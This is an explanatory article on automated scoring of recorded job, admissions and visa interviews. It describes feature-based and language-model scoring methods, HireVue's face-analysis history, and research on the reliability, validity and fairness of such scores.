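# Automated Scoring of Job, Admissions and Visa Interviews: Validity, Fairness, Opacity and Accountability

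## How an interview recording becomes a score

Automated interview scoring uses software to assign a number, grade, ranking or flag to a person's interview answers. Most often, the person gives those answers in an asynchronous interview, recording replies to set questions with no interviewer present. Employers are the main users. Universities and the bodies that vet visa applicants also use recorded interviews, but vary in how much of the judging they leave to software. Usually, a vendor supplies the scoring system and a separate organisation, the user, makes decisions with it.

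In a recorded first-round job interview, an applicant receives a link, switches on a webcam at home and answers a handful of questions against a countdown. The format appeals to employers mostly because they have so many applicants to screen. The UK's Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) reports a record 141 applications for each graduate role. The Japanese bank MUFG uses software from the American vendor HireVue to assess graduate applicants' video answers, which spares its recruiters much of the early screening, according to HireVue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026). *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes recorded interviews as replacing face-to-face ones, and AI assessment of the answers as widespread.

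Estimates of how many employers use AI interviews vary widely. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, and 52% said they already use structured AI interviews. The figure rises to 73% when those who plan to start within a year are included, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, found in December 2025 that only 27% of 1,908 respondents reported any use of AI in recruiting, including for tasks such as résumé parsing and scheduling. In an August 2025 Resume.org poll, summarised in HR Tech Feed's *Survey*, 57% of companies used AI in hiring and 34% of those used it for interviews, which is about one company in five overall.

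The lower figures are probably more accurate for the average employer. But they understate how often applicants encounter these tools, because large organisations adopt them more often and interview far more people. In SHRM's sample, 60% of the largest organisations used AI somewhere in their HR work, compared with 33% of small ones. Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* reports that 63% of the 2,950 active job seekers Greenhouse surveyed had already had an interview with an AI. British graduate recruiters seem more cautious. In ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), people alone still ran 94 to 100% of in-person interviews, group tasks and role plays, although 62% of employers expected to use AI in recruitment in future.

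A university's recorded interview looks much the same to the applicant. Business schools began asking for short video answers in the early 2010s, largely so that admissions staff could see applicants they had no time to meet. Staff watched the videos themselves. Caltech has since used software to question some applicants about their research, though people still judge the results. The recent polls cover employers but not admissions offices, so any percentage for universities would be a guess.

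The third setting is the credibility interview, which comes before a student visa. The interviewer asks why the applicant chose the course and the university, and who is paying, to judge whether they truly intend to study. In the UK, many universities hold these interviews because they can lose their licence to sponsor students if the Home Office refuses too many of their applicants' visas. A grade matters less here than a flag that someone should look at the case again. The hiring polls do not cover this setting either.

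### Asking and scoring

An AI interviewer is software that asks questions and follow-ups in conversation. It may or may not also score the answers, so figures for "AI interviews" do not necessarily measure the use of automated scoring. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) presents an open-source system that separates the two tasks. It runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that can read an answer and produce a rating with written reasons. One instance of the model asks questions to draw out information, and another, the judge, rates what the applicant has said. An employer could run only the interviewer, and its recruiters would then receive a transcript and no score.

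The reverse arrangement, the conventional asynchronous interview, is older. Its questions are fixed and no person or machine responds to the answers, but software may score them all. Surveys tend not to distinguish between these arrangements. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 23% of hiring managers use AI to conduct pre-screen interviews, and 21% use it in interviews to write questions, take notes or summarise answers. AI can do any of these things without producing a score. Applicants often don't know how AI is being used either. Recruiting Headlines reports that 70% of the job seekers in Greenhouse's survey said no one had clearly told them upfront that AI would evaluate them.

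Software that only asks the questions still has some influence on the outcome, because a recruiter who judges the transcript relies on the answers to those questions. Stuart and colleagues tested four versions of their automated interviewer on 30 simulated applicants, and the versions that were given the scoring criteria drew out clearly more usable information than the versions that weren't.

### From recording to decision

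Most scoring systems pass through the same stages, whatever happens inside the model.

The first step is the recording. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a study by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, largely HireVue staff, describes interviews of five or six questions. Applicants had up to three minutes for each question and spoke for about a minute and three-quarters. Other systems allow less time. A vendor in India gave its test candidates thirty seconds to think and one minute to talk. Each question usually targets one quality. To assess dependability, HireVue asks about a time when the applicant had trouble keeping a commitment because of other priorities.

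Next, speech recognition software turns the recorded speech into a written transcript. Its mistakes affect every later step and are more common for some speakers than for others. *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that withholds the score when the transcription software has very low confidence in its output because of background noise, a faint voice or an unexpected language. The system then shows an "Insufficient Data Error" and sends the recording to a person. Because this check relies on the software's own confidence rating, it misses transcripts that are wrong but rated with high confidence.

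A statistical model cannot work on a transcript or a video directly, so the system converts the material into features, which are simply numbers describing it. One feature might be whether the word "agreed" occurs, another how far the pitch of the voice rises and falls. The model then combines the features into a score. In the simplest kind it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

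score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here the x's are the features of one answer and the b's are the weights. To set the weights, the developers collect many answers that already have a target value, such as a human rating, and use a training procedure that searches for the weights that bring the formula's output closest to those targets. The weights then stay fixed, and the same formula scores every new answer.

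Each answer yields one or more scores, which the system combines. In a call centre that Liff and colleagues studied, four questions produced scores for five qualities. The system averaged the communication scores from all four answers, took the scores for the other qualities from their own questions, and combined the five into a single interview score. Leutner and colleagues explain that HireVue then ranks the candidates. The user may also set a cutoff, the score below which a candidate goes no further.

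The cutoff largely determines how much human judgment remains. Suppose an employer asks each of 141 applicants for a graduate job five questions. At a minute and three-quarters per answer, a recruiter would need about twenty hours to watch everyone, but only about three to watch the top twenty. The employer can truthfully say that she makes the final choice, but the other 121 applicants are rejected on the ranking alone. Greenhouse advises its customers to have a recruiter review the scores before anyone advances or is rejected, according to Human Resources Director. This review protects applicants much better if the recruiter watches the recordings than if she only looks over the scores.

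Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, distinguish what the software may do within the workflow (observe, recommend, prepare a step or carry it out) from who has authority over the employment decision, though vendors' descriptions often merge the two. None of the 40 works they coded established that software could safely take the final decision alone. In China, 周 (2026), in *AI辅助面试火爆 算法打分靠谱吗？*, a report for China National Radio, found that companies used AI interview tools mainly as a first screen for jobs such as customer service, sales and data labelling. HR staff or line managers decided afterwards, but candidates screened out by the software never reached them. One university careers platform dropped such a tool after a half-year trial. Its recruitment head said that the software sometimes hurt people who expressed themselves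 badly but could do the technical work.

### One answer, three ways of scoring

An invented applicant, Dana, gets the prompt "describe a conflict at work". Shortened a little, her answer runs:

"At the café, a colleague kept leaving the closing jobs to me. I was annoyed, but before our next shift I asked her what was going on. She was running for the last bus. So we agreed that she'd do her share first and I'd lock up, which mostly worked."

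**Hand-built features of words, voice and face.** In the oldest of the three methods, people first decide what to measure. Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020) describe it in unusual detail in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*. They worked for Aspiring Minds, the vendor with the one-minute answers, and collected 5,845 videos from 810 jobseekers in the US, India, the UK and elsewhere in Europe. They wanted to grade positive emotion, calmness, confidence and engagement, which they called social skills, but later dropped one of the four.

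Their software would analyze Dana's face fifteen times a second, measuring the strength of 17 facial movements, such as the upward curl of a lip, and six aspects of how she holds and turns her head. It then reduces each movement to eleven summary figures, because an average alone could be the same for one broad smile in an otherwise blank minute as for a faint smile throughout. Five occupational psychologists voted on which movements should count for or against each skill, and the model could use only those. The software also takes nearly 2,000 measurements of the rhythm, stress and intonation of her voice and compresses them into a smaller set.

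Recruiters, trainers and psychologists of several ethnic backgrounds rated the videos on a five-point scale, and the model learned to predict the average rating. Each video had at least five raters after the team removed those who disagreed too much with the rest. Dana might score 3.8 for positive emotion and 3.1 for calmness. If she had given a different answer about the closing jobs with the same facial expressions and tone of voice, she would have scored about the same. Aspiring Minds graded the content of answers separately. Other systems of this type also use simple word features. Liff and colleagues mention a 2022 personality study by Hickman and colleagues that used word count alongside pitch, head position and facial movements.

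Singhania and colleagues also trained a neural network that found its own patterns in the face images, without psychologists choosing them. It did no better than the simpler model on two of the three remaining skills, and better on the third. Where the two are equally accurate, they recommend the simpler model, because a network that finds its own patterns can use signs of a person's identity that are unrelated to behaviour.

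**Transcripts and trained raters.** The second method uses only the words, not the face or voice. Liff and colleagues built models for fifteen workplace competencies, including team orientation, composure and problem solving. Their system turns Dana's transcript into two sets of features. The first is a long checklist of words, with a 1 for each word that occurs and a 0 for each that does not. In Dana's case, "asked" gets a 1 and "apologised" gets a 0. The checklist ignores context, so it records that "annoyed" occurred but not who was annoyed or what came of it. The second set comes from RoBERTa, an older language model much smaller than current ones. It represents text as 768 numbers that depend on the surrounding words, so "closing" is represented differently in "closing jobs" and "closing a sale".

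For the targets, HireVue hired thirty people with little experience of rating interviews and trained them, first in a general session of up to two hours and then for an hour or more on each competency. They used a rubric, a written scale saying what a poor, adequate or strong answer contains, with five levels from Novice to Expert and examples of behaviour. At least two people rated each answer, and each rater got through almost 2,500 of them. The model's job is to reproduce the averaged ratings. It uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

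Σ(rating − score)² + λΣb²

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights so that the model does not rely heavily on a word that happened to occur in a few highly rated answers. λ sets the strength of the second penalty. The final HireVue models add a third penalty, on differences between demographic groups. To choose the settings, the developers split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested once.

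Dana's answer might score 3.4 for team orientation. The score predicts the rating that people trained like HireVue's raters would give an answer worded like this. Those raters watched the videos but were told to judge only the content, while the model receives only text. If a warm smile raised a rating anyway, the model can learn that effect only through words that warm people happen to use.

**A general language model with a rubric.** The third method does not require previously rated interviews. The user writes a rubric and gives it to a general-purpose language model with the transcript. For Dana's question, the low level might read "blames the other person and takes no action", the middle level "raises the problem directly", and the high level "finds out the other side's reasons, agrees a remedy and checks that it holds". The model returns a level and a justification. The justification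 might be that Dana asked for her colleague's reasons and agreed a fair split but said little about whether it lasted.

Stuart and colleagues have their judge give a probability for each level instead of a single grade. If Dana's résumé contains nothing about conflict, the judge should start at one third each for low, medium and high. After her first answer, the probabilities might move to 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. The interviewer then asks how she knew the arrangement was working. She describes checking in with her colleague two weeks later, and the probabilities move to 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The researchers measure each move as half the sum of the absolute changes, which is about 0.23 for Dana's first answer. In their tests, the average move across all the qualities in the rubric shrank from 0.062 after the first exchange to 0.021 after the twelfth, which means the judge's probabilities were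 stabilizing.

One version of the judge reread everything from scratch at each turn. Its estimates shifted even when the applicant only repeated earlier evidence, and it passed 0% of the tests for that case. When the researchers gave the judge its previous estimate to start from, it passed 87%.

It is harder to say whether the opinion was right. Stuart and colleagues have tested the system only on 180 simulated applicants, each played by a language model following a fixed ability profile. They could tell which of six profiles an applicant had 76.1% of the time from the final ratings, but only 16.7% of the time from the résumé alone, the same as guessing. This is decent evidence that the questions and ratings capture some information about ability, but a language model acting out a profile, with the rubric in its instructions, is much easier to assess than a nervous graduate. Stuart and colleagues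 call the simulation a coarse indicator.

Commercial products in China now work in a partly similar way. According to 周, the employer sets the qualities to assess, the questions and the scoring points in advance, and the software transcribes each answer and compares its meaning with those points.

### Ratings are not performance

A model trained on human ratings learns to reproduce them, so if raters give higher scores to a tidy story, the model will too. Liff and colleagues acknowledge that their own model will reflect any errors in the target it is trained to predict. Singhania and colleagues state that their confidence score represents whether an average viewer would agree that the candidate projects confidence. It does not measure whether the candidate is confident or whether confidence helps them sell more insurance.

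Developers could train a model directly on job performance, and Leutner and colleagues allow for a performance measure as the target. But an employer has performance records only for the people it hired, often too few in any one job, and those records are frequently another person's ratings anyway. Ratings of interview answers are cheaper and cover everyone who applied. The rubric method avoids the raters, but its standard comes from whoever wrote the rubric and from what the language model learned in training, and neither is necessarily linked to job performance.

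The correlation, written r, is the usual way to express how closely two such measures go together. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, people's positions on one measure fix their positions on the other exactly; at 0, knowing one doesn't help predict the other by a straight line; below 0, high values on one tend to go with low values on the other. Calculating r means multiplying how far each person is above or below average on one measure by the same figure for the other, both in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values spread), then averaging the products over everyone. People who are high on both measures or low on both raise r, while people who are high on one and low on the other lower it.

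In the validation study by Liff and colleagues, HireVue's scores matched trained raters' judgments more closely than they predicted performance at work. The scores correlated .66 on average with the judgments and .24 with measures of performance, before any statistical corrections. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .66 means that about 73 of every 100 people in the top half on the score are also in the top half on the ratings. At .24, about 58 of 100 are in the top half on performance, where chance would give 50. That may well be useful to an employer screening thousands of people, but it is weak grounds for rejecting one applicant just below the cutoff. Because matching past ratings differs from predicting performance, Zhao and Wei warn that a better result on past data does not prove better hiring.

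### The rise and partial retreat of face analysis

HireVue once used the first method, scoring facial movements as well as speech, and became the company most publicly associated with the practice. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission accusing HireVue of unfair and deceptive practices. EPIC objected to both the face analysis and the secrecy of the algorithms behind the scores. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed visual analysis from its assessments. The company said software had become so much better at analysing language that facial data now added little.

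Later accounts from the company are consistent with that announcement. Leutner and colleagues described a scoring method in October 2021 that starts from transcribed speech. Liff and colleagues give three reasons for using text alone: earlier research had found larger group differences in models that included nonverbal behaviour, some models that use facial images work less well on people with darker skin, and applicants may dislike having a machine analyse their expressions. HireVue still used facial images in its research to check the scores for group differences. When applicants had not stated their gender, race or age, the company used software to predict them from video thumbnails, but it did not use those predictions in the scoring.

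Not all other vendors have followed. Some current Chinese products still use speaking rate and facial features to help set the score, according to 周, who does not name them. In the Resume.org poll, 59% of the American companies that use AI for interviews said that it assesses tone or body language, and 58% that it collects facial recognition data, HR Tech Feed reports. These percentages should be treated with caution because the respondents were employees with some knowledge of their company's hiring, who may not know what the software computes. A system can also collect facial data to confirm an applicant's identity without scoring expressions. HireVue now sells an AI interviewer that, according to Hirevue's 2026 report, works by "combining science and voice". The phrase could mean that the sound of the voice affects the result, or only that applicants speak their answers aloud.

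## Whether the same answer gets the same score

Suppose Dana's transcript goes through the scoring software twice. A fixed formula like HireVue's will give it the same score both times. A general language model may not, because it picks each word of its reply with some randomness from the likely ones. Users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some models' ratings still vary at the lowest setting.

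Reliability is how consistently the same person or answer gets the same score. Researchers can rescore one answer with the same software, which isolates the software's randomness. They can also interview the same person again, which adds variation from good and bad days and from the person choosing a different story to tell. Liff and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.72 for HireVue's scores. Researchers can also give one answer to two raters, or two models, and compare the scores.

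Low reliability limits what a score can predict. Classical test theory, psychology's standard account of measurement error, treats each score X as a true value T plus random error E. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Random error has nothing to do with job performance, so it only dilutes the correlation between the score and performance. The observed correlation equals the one the true values would have, multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Since no correlation can exceed 1,

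observed validity ≤ √reliability

If a score has a reliability of 0.5, its correlation with performance can be at most 0.71. Interview scores rarely correlate that strongly, but random error still weakens their correlations. A score that would correlate 0.30 with performance if it were free of error would correlate only 0.21. The reliability used in these calculations should account for every source of random error, including the applicant having a bad day. Reliability estimated from rescoring alone leaves out most of these sources and makes the maximum correlation look too high.

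### The Scale Collapse audit

Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, tested how consistently language models rate interview answers. They took ten questions, each with an example of a good answer, from a popular online collection of interview-preparation material. The questions covered topics such as a failure, a conflict with a teammate and tough feedback. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all current in March 2026, rated the answers.

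The researchers told each model that it was an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon hiring a mid-level or senior software engineer. They asked it for about 200 words of feedback and one of five ratings: No Hire, Leaning No Hire, Leaning Hire, Hire or Strong Hire. The prompt contained no rubric. They set the temperature to zero, or as low as the model allowed. They ran some but not all combinations of question, company, level and model, repeating each one 10 to 50 times, and collected 4,600 ratings.

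Of those ratings, 77.2% were Leaning Hire. Another 14.0% were Leaning No Hire and 8.4% were Hire. Strong Hire made up 0.43%, and no model ever chose No Hire. To summarise this bunching, the audit uses entropy, which measures how evenly the ratings spread over the categories:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of ratings in each category. H would be 1.609 if the models used all five categories equally, and it came to 0.707. Raising e to that power gives 2.03, the "effective number" of categories: the ratings were about as spread out as if the models had used two categories equally often. This is the scale collapse of the title.

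For rescoring, the audit reports the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the differences between answers with the differences between repeats of the same answer:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between repeats)

The audit's reliability coefficient approaches 1 when a model's repeated ratings of the same answer differ little compared with the differences between answers. It ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. According to the audit's text, only one model passed 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but its table lists three that did.

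Agreement between different models was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers who use it usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The models differed partly in how they ranked the answers. Kendall's W, which compares only the rankings and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of models.

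The most expensive models also gave lower scores than the cheapest, averaging 2.67 on the five-point scale compared with 2.98, and their scores were lower or equal on every question. For the answers about conflict and tough feedback, GPT-5.4-pro returned "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini returned "Leaning Hire" every time.

### What ten model answers can show

All ten answers came from a collection that thousands of people had endorsed, so they were probably of similar quality, and similar ratings may be partly correct. Human recruiters' ratings also cluster. A better test would include some terrible answers and some outstanding ones. The models' average ratings were below Hire on every question, but the audit has no human ratings of the same answers to show whether this was too harsh.

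Similar answers also lower the reliability figures. Suppose a model's repeated ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.1 of a grade. If its average ratings for different answers have a standard deviation of only 0.075, the lowest in the audit, the ICC is 0.075² / (0.075² + 0.1²), or 0.36. If they have a standard deviation of 0.68, the highest in the audit, the ICC is 0.98, even though the noise is the same.

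All of GPT-5.4-mini's repeat ratings matched for 60 to 80% of the items, depending on the run, yet its ICC was only 0.34 because it rated nearly everything Leaning Hire. Gemini 3 Flash's repeats all matched for just 20% of the items, but its ICC was 0.73 because it spread its ratings further apart. An employer would have trouble ranking applicants with either model, because GPT-5.4-mini hardly separates them and Gemini 3 Flash gives some of them different ratings on each run. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings did vary widely, with repeats that scattered by up to 0.42 of a grade.

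Reliability can be very high when the things rated plainly differ. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models repeatedly rated 12 personal profiles that the researchers had built in distinct tiers. The average ICC was 0.965, and Kendall's W between models was 0.948. Real applicants presumably differ less than those profiles but more than ten polished answers, though applicants near a cutoff will tend to resemble each other.

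The audit's claim that the same answer can move by two grades depending on the type of question goes beyond its evidence. Each question had its own answer, so the design cannot separate the effect of the question from the quality of the answer. The two-grade example also does not hold the model constant, since it compares most models' rating of the "tell me about yourself" answer with Gemini 3 Flash's rating of an answer about not knowing something.

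The other claim is that models from one company can disagree more than models from rival companies. This rests on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro, whose rankings correlated at 0.31 for senior roles and 0.25 for mid-level ones. Other pairs from a single company agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 for two Gemini models and 0.89 for two Claude models. With only ten answers, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.8.

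The finding that some models contradict themselves doesn't depend on human ratings or on how good the answers were, and research outside hiring supports it. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language models judged the same texts three times. On the MTBench benchmark, agreement between a model's own runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old, and on another benchmark the newer and larger models were more consistent. Consistency also depended on which quality was being judged. When rating summaries, some models were consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency, so a vendor's consistency figure for one competency may not apply to another.

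### Rewording the answer, rewriting the prompt

Applicants rarely word an answer the same way twice, so it also matters whether a change of wording changes the score. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, had a language model write synthetic interview answers, each in a standard, a conversational and a concise version. In the first stage, 27 sets of three counted as equivalent in content and deserving the same decision. A system that scored each answer against set criteria gave all three versions the same recommendation in 23 of those sets.

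A second system, which classified the evidence in each answer instead of scoring it, managed 25. In one set, about duplicate customer orders, it advanced one version of the applicant and rejected the other two. AI also mostly judged whether versions were equivalent, so some of the inconsistencies may be reasonable responses to real differences in content. Even when the content is the same, wording should have some effect on the result if communication is part of the job.

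The user probably has more control over the prompt than over the applicant's wording. Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026), whose work Alsayed cites, studied how the choice of model, the prompting and the evaluation design affect interview scores. Zhu and colleagues tried only one minimal prompt, with no rubric. Each model therefore had to apply its own standard for a senior engineer at Google, which may explain some of the disagreement between models.

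In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) wrote detailed rubrics and compared six models on answers from aspiring school principals in Tennessee, who had written short replies to one hiring dilemma and explained in an interview how they would recruit teachers. Each model scored the answers with the instructions alone, then with worked examples, then with examples and step-by-step reasons for the scores. Scores varied less with more capable models and more detailed prompts, and they aligned strongly with the scores trained people gave.

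The structure of the task can also matter. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) examined selection interviews that assess qualities such as empathy and ethical judgment. A large model first cleaned up the transcript, then scored each criterion separately, using three scored examples as a guide. Agreement with the reference scores, corrected for chance and with larger penalties for bigger misses, averaged 0.62, compared with 0.32 for models specially trained for the task. Together, these results suggest that the audit's figures reflect careless use of a language model more than careful use, but they don't show that any particular employer is careful.

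### Human interviewers vary too

The alternative to software is usually a recruiter, and recruiters are inconsistent too. Morales and López (2026) systematically review the factors that undermine the reliability and validity of employment interviews. Rubin and Grissom point out that people scoring many texts get tired and their standards drift, so they need regular recalibration. Software doesn't get tired, which is an advantage when hundreds of people apply for one job.

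In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), a study of student assessment, two human raters agreed with each other at an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.45. Four larger language-model raters agreed among themselves at 0.77 to 0.91, and four smaller ones at 0.60 to 0.81, but the smaller ones agreed with the humans at less than 0.20. On one item, whether a student's questions suggested specific causes of symptoms, the models' scores were highly consistent with each other but far from the human scores. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

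Models trained on human ratings have a better record here. In *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, Koenig and colleagues (2023) bring together six studies from selection systems in use and conclude that machine learning can score written and spoken answers as accurately and reliably as human judges. Because the finding is about trained models, it may not apply to a general model given a short prompt.

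Language models have one further advantage, which is that repetition is cheap. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

provided the errors are independent. Averaging ten ratings would lift even Claude Haiku's 0.16 to about 0.66. Few employers could afford to have ten recruiters watch every video. Averaging removes only the random part of the error, though. If a model is always too harsh on people who describe a conflict, ten ratings will be as harsh as one.

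### When the model changes

A vendor that builds on another company's language model may switch to a new version without telling the employer, or may not notice that the version has changed. Suppose an employer invites everyone rated Leaning Hire or better, and halfway through the hiring round its vendor replaces GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.4-pro. In Zhu and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4-mini always rates the answer about conflict high enough for an invitation, while GPT-5.4-pro always rates it too low. Two applicants who gave that answer, one before the switch and one after, would get opposite results. Rescoring either applicant with the model that first scored them would not reveal the problem, because each model gives that answer the same rating every time.

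Those two models are different products from the same generation, and an ordinary update may change less. The closest evidence on updates comes from a labour-market study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which examines language-model ratings of 1,100 task-occupation pairs. The consistency of ratings between versions of the same company's models was 0.841 for OpenAI and 0.745 for Google. These figures measure only how similarly two versions order the pairs, not whether one version rates them all higher or lower. An update that lowered every rating by half a grade would not change the figures, but it would make an employer with a fixed cutoff reject many more people.

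If a new version shifts every score by the same amount, an employer can score a set of past answers with both versions and move the cutoff by the average difference. If the new version also changes the order of the applicants, no single adjustment will correct the ranking, and the employer has to rescore everyone in the round with the same version. This is easy enough if the employer has kept the transcripts and the rejected applicants are still available.

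Educational testing faces the same problem. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a paper from the American testing organisation ETS, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) call for studies showing that a language model's scores stay consistent over time, and for continued comparison with human ratings once the system is in use. Fixed formulas need some of this monitoring too. HireVue's weights may stay the same for years, but a change in the speech recognition software can give the same recording a different transcript and a different score.

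## What the score measures

A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. If software gave Dana one point for every ten words, her transcript would get the same score on each run, but that score would not measure team orientation.

A construct is psychologists' term for the quality a score should capture, and construct validity is the evidence that the score reflects that quality and not something else. Since nobody can observe Dana's team orientation directly, researchers rely on correlations, usually through two tests that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out in 1959. The first is convergent validity, which requires a score for team orientation to agree with other measures of it, such as trained people's ratings. The second is discriminant validity, which requires the score to agree less with measures of different qualities, such as composure. The word counter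 might do quite well on the first test, because raters often give higher ratings to people who say more. It would fail the second, because its scores would agree about equally well with ratings of almost any quality.

### Personality in mock interviews

Much of the research concerns the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists usually use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. In an early study, *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) tested a commercial IBM product that inferred personality from language. They found no evidence that its scores for extraversion or conscientiousness were valid, and its scores for neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) correlated with people's ratings in the opposite direction from what theory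 predicts.

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, built their own models from 1,073 mock interviews, using one sample of paid online workers and two of American students. Most participants rated their own personality, and trained observers also rated it from the videos. The team trained some models to predict the self-ratings and others to predict the observers' ratings, using the same words, voice measurements and facial movements for both.

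The self-rating models' predictions correlated only 0.12 on average with the self-ratings of people who were not in the training data. For the observer models, the average correlation with observers' ratings was 0.40. When the team applied the models to a different sample, which had answered different questions, the averages were about 0.07 and 0.37. The small drop for the observer models is encouraging for vendors that let employers write their own questions.

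The observer models probably did better because observers and software work from the same few minutes of video, whereas people rating themselves can draw on their whole lives. The two kinds of rating also correlated weakly, at 0.33 for extraversion and 0.09 for conscientiousness. So the better models estimate what a stranger would conclude about Dana from a short video, which may differ a lot from how organised she is at work. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency across samples could partly reflect observers' shared stereotypes about appearance.

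Some traits were much easier to score than others. The observer models averaged 0.65 for extraversion and 0.27 for emotional stability. In all three samples, extraversion scores rose when interviewees said more, spoke louder and faster, and varied their smiles. Conscientiousness scores rose with more words and longer words, and agreeableness scores with phrases containing "help". These cues are plausible, but word count raised the scores for both extraversion and conscientiousness.

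The evidence that the models' scores measured distinct traits was weaker. Scores for different traits correlated with each other at about 0.31, not far below the 0.40 correlation between scores and observers' ratings of the same trait. In the third sample, the only one whose questions targeted the Big Five, there was no gap between the two correlations.

School grades offer another check, because conscientious people tend to get better grades, while extraversion has little consistent relation to them. When models from the first sample scored the second, high-school grades correlated 0.22 with the extraversion score and only 0.11 with the conscientiousness score. With models from the third sample, both correlations were 0.21, so in both cases the extraversion score reflected something besides extraversion.

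Real applicants have more reason to present themselves well than volunteers do. Stevenor and colleagues trained models on low-stakes interviews and applied them to 107 people in high-stakes ones. The scores resembled interviewers' ratings more than the applicants' self-ratings or their references' ratings. Although the models used text features that represent meaning, their scores for every trait except emotional stability correlated strongly with the number of words spoken. Some correlation is reasonable because longer answers often contain more evidence, but scores for four traits that all rise with length are unlikely to be very distinct from one another.

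### Language models and cognitive ability

General language models can rate personality too. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions, which they answered by typing. The researchers gave Llama 3.1, a now-old Meta model, each question and answer with a behavioural rating scale. Its scores had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.68 among the students and 0.73 among the workers. The corresponding figures for a model that the team had trained on human ratings were 0.55 and 0.66.

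This agreement is impressive for a model with no examples to follow, but it mainly shows that the model applied the rating scale much as people did. The human ratings were only loosely related to how participants described their own personality. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.35 among students and about zero among workers.

Sylvara and colleagues also found weak discriminant validity, and concluded that the method of assessment affected the scores more than the trait did. Short answers may be part of the reason, because it is hard to tell five traits apart from little text. Participants typed an average of 48 words per question, compared with 166 in the baseline spoken interviews with human interviewers.

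Cognitive ability seems easier to score, since developers can train a model on the results of tests with right answers. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, trained models to predict general mental ability, verbal ability, and intellect as judged by strangers. Across two samples of mock interviews, the words people used were the best predictors, and voice and facial behaviour added nothing. Employers therefore have little reason to analyse facial behaviour when assessing cognitive ability.

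The model trained on strangers' impressions of intellect agreed more closely with other measures than the impressions themselves did, plausibly because a model averages out the quirks of individual raters. But it also had limited discriminant validity, and all three models picked up similar behaviour despite their different labels.

### HireVue's fifteen competencies

HireVue's own validation study is much larger and uses real applicants. Liff and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in June 2024. Fourteen of their 15 text-only models were trained on between 1,386 and 2,829 rated answers each. The communication model was trained on 29,948, because raters judged communication in every answer. The other checks mostly used separate groups of people.

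| Check | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score against trained raters, same competency | The rated answers above | 0.66 on average, from 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Scores for different competencies against each other | 48,252 assessments in 34 organisational samples | 0.58 on average |
| Same competency, same person, later interview | 181,745 pairs of answers, about 43 days apart on average | 0.72 on average, from 0.51 to 0.82 |
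| Largest gap to a group's disadvantage | The rated answers above | 0.14 standard deviations |
| Score against job performance | 1,124 workers in five organisations | 0.24 on average, from 0.20 to 0.27 |

The convergent correlation of 0.66 is stronger than it looks, because the raters disagreed among themselves and random error in their ratings limits how high it can go. The reliability of their averaged ratings also happens to be 0.66, so even an error-free score could be expected to correlate with them at only √0.66, or about 0.81.

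The 0.58 correlation between scores for different competencies is more troubling. If the models measured fifteen clearly separate qualities, these scores should correlate far less with each other than each does with human ratings of its own competency. If an employer scores five competencies and every pair correlates 0.58, about two-thirds of the variation in the five scores, (1 + 4 × 0.58) / 5, lies along one dimension, something like "gives good interview answers". The average of the five scores mostly measures that dimension.

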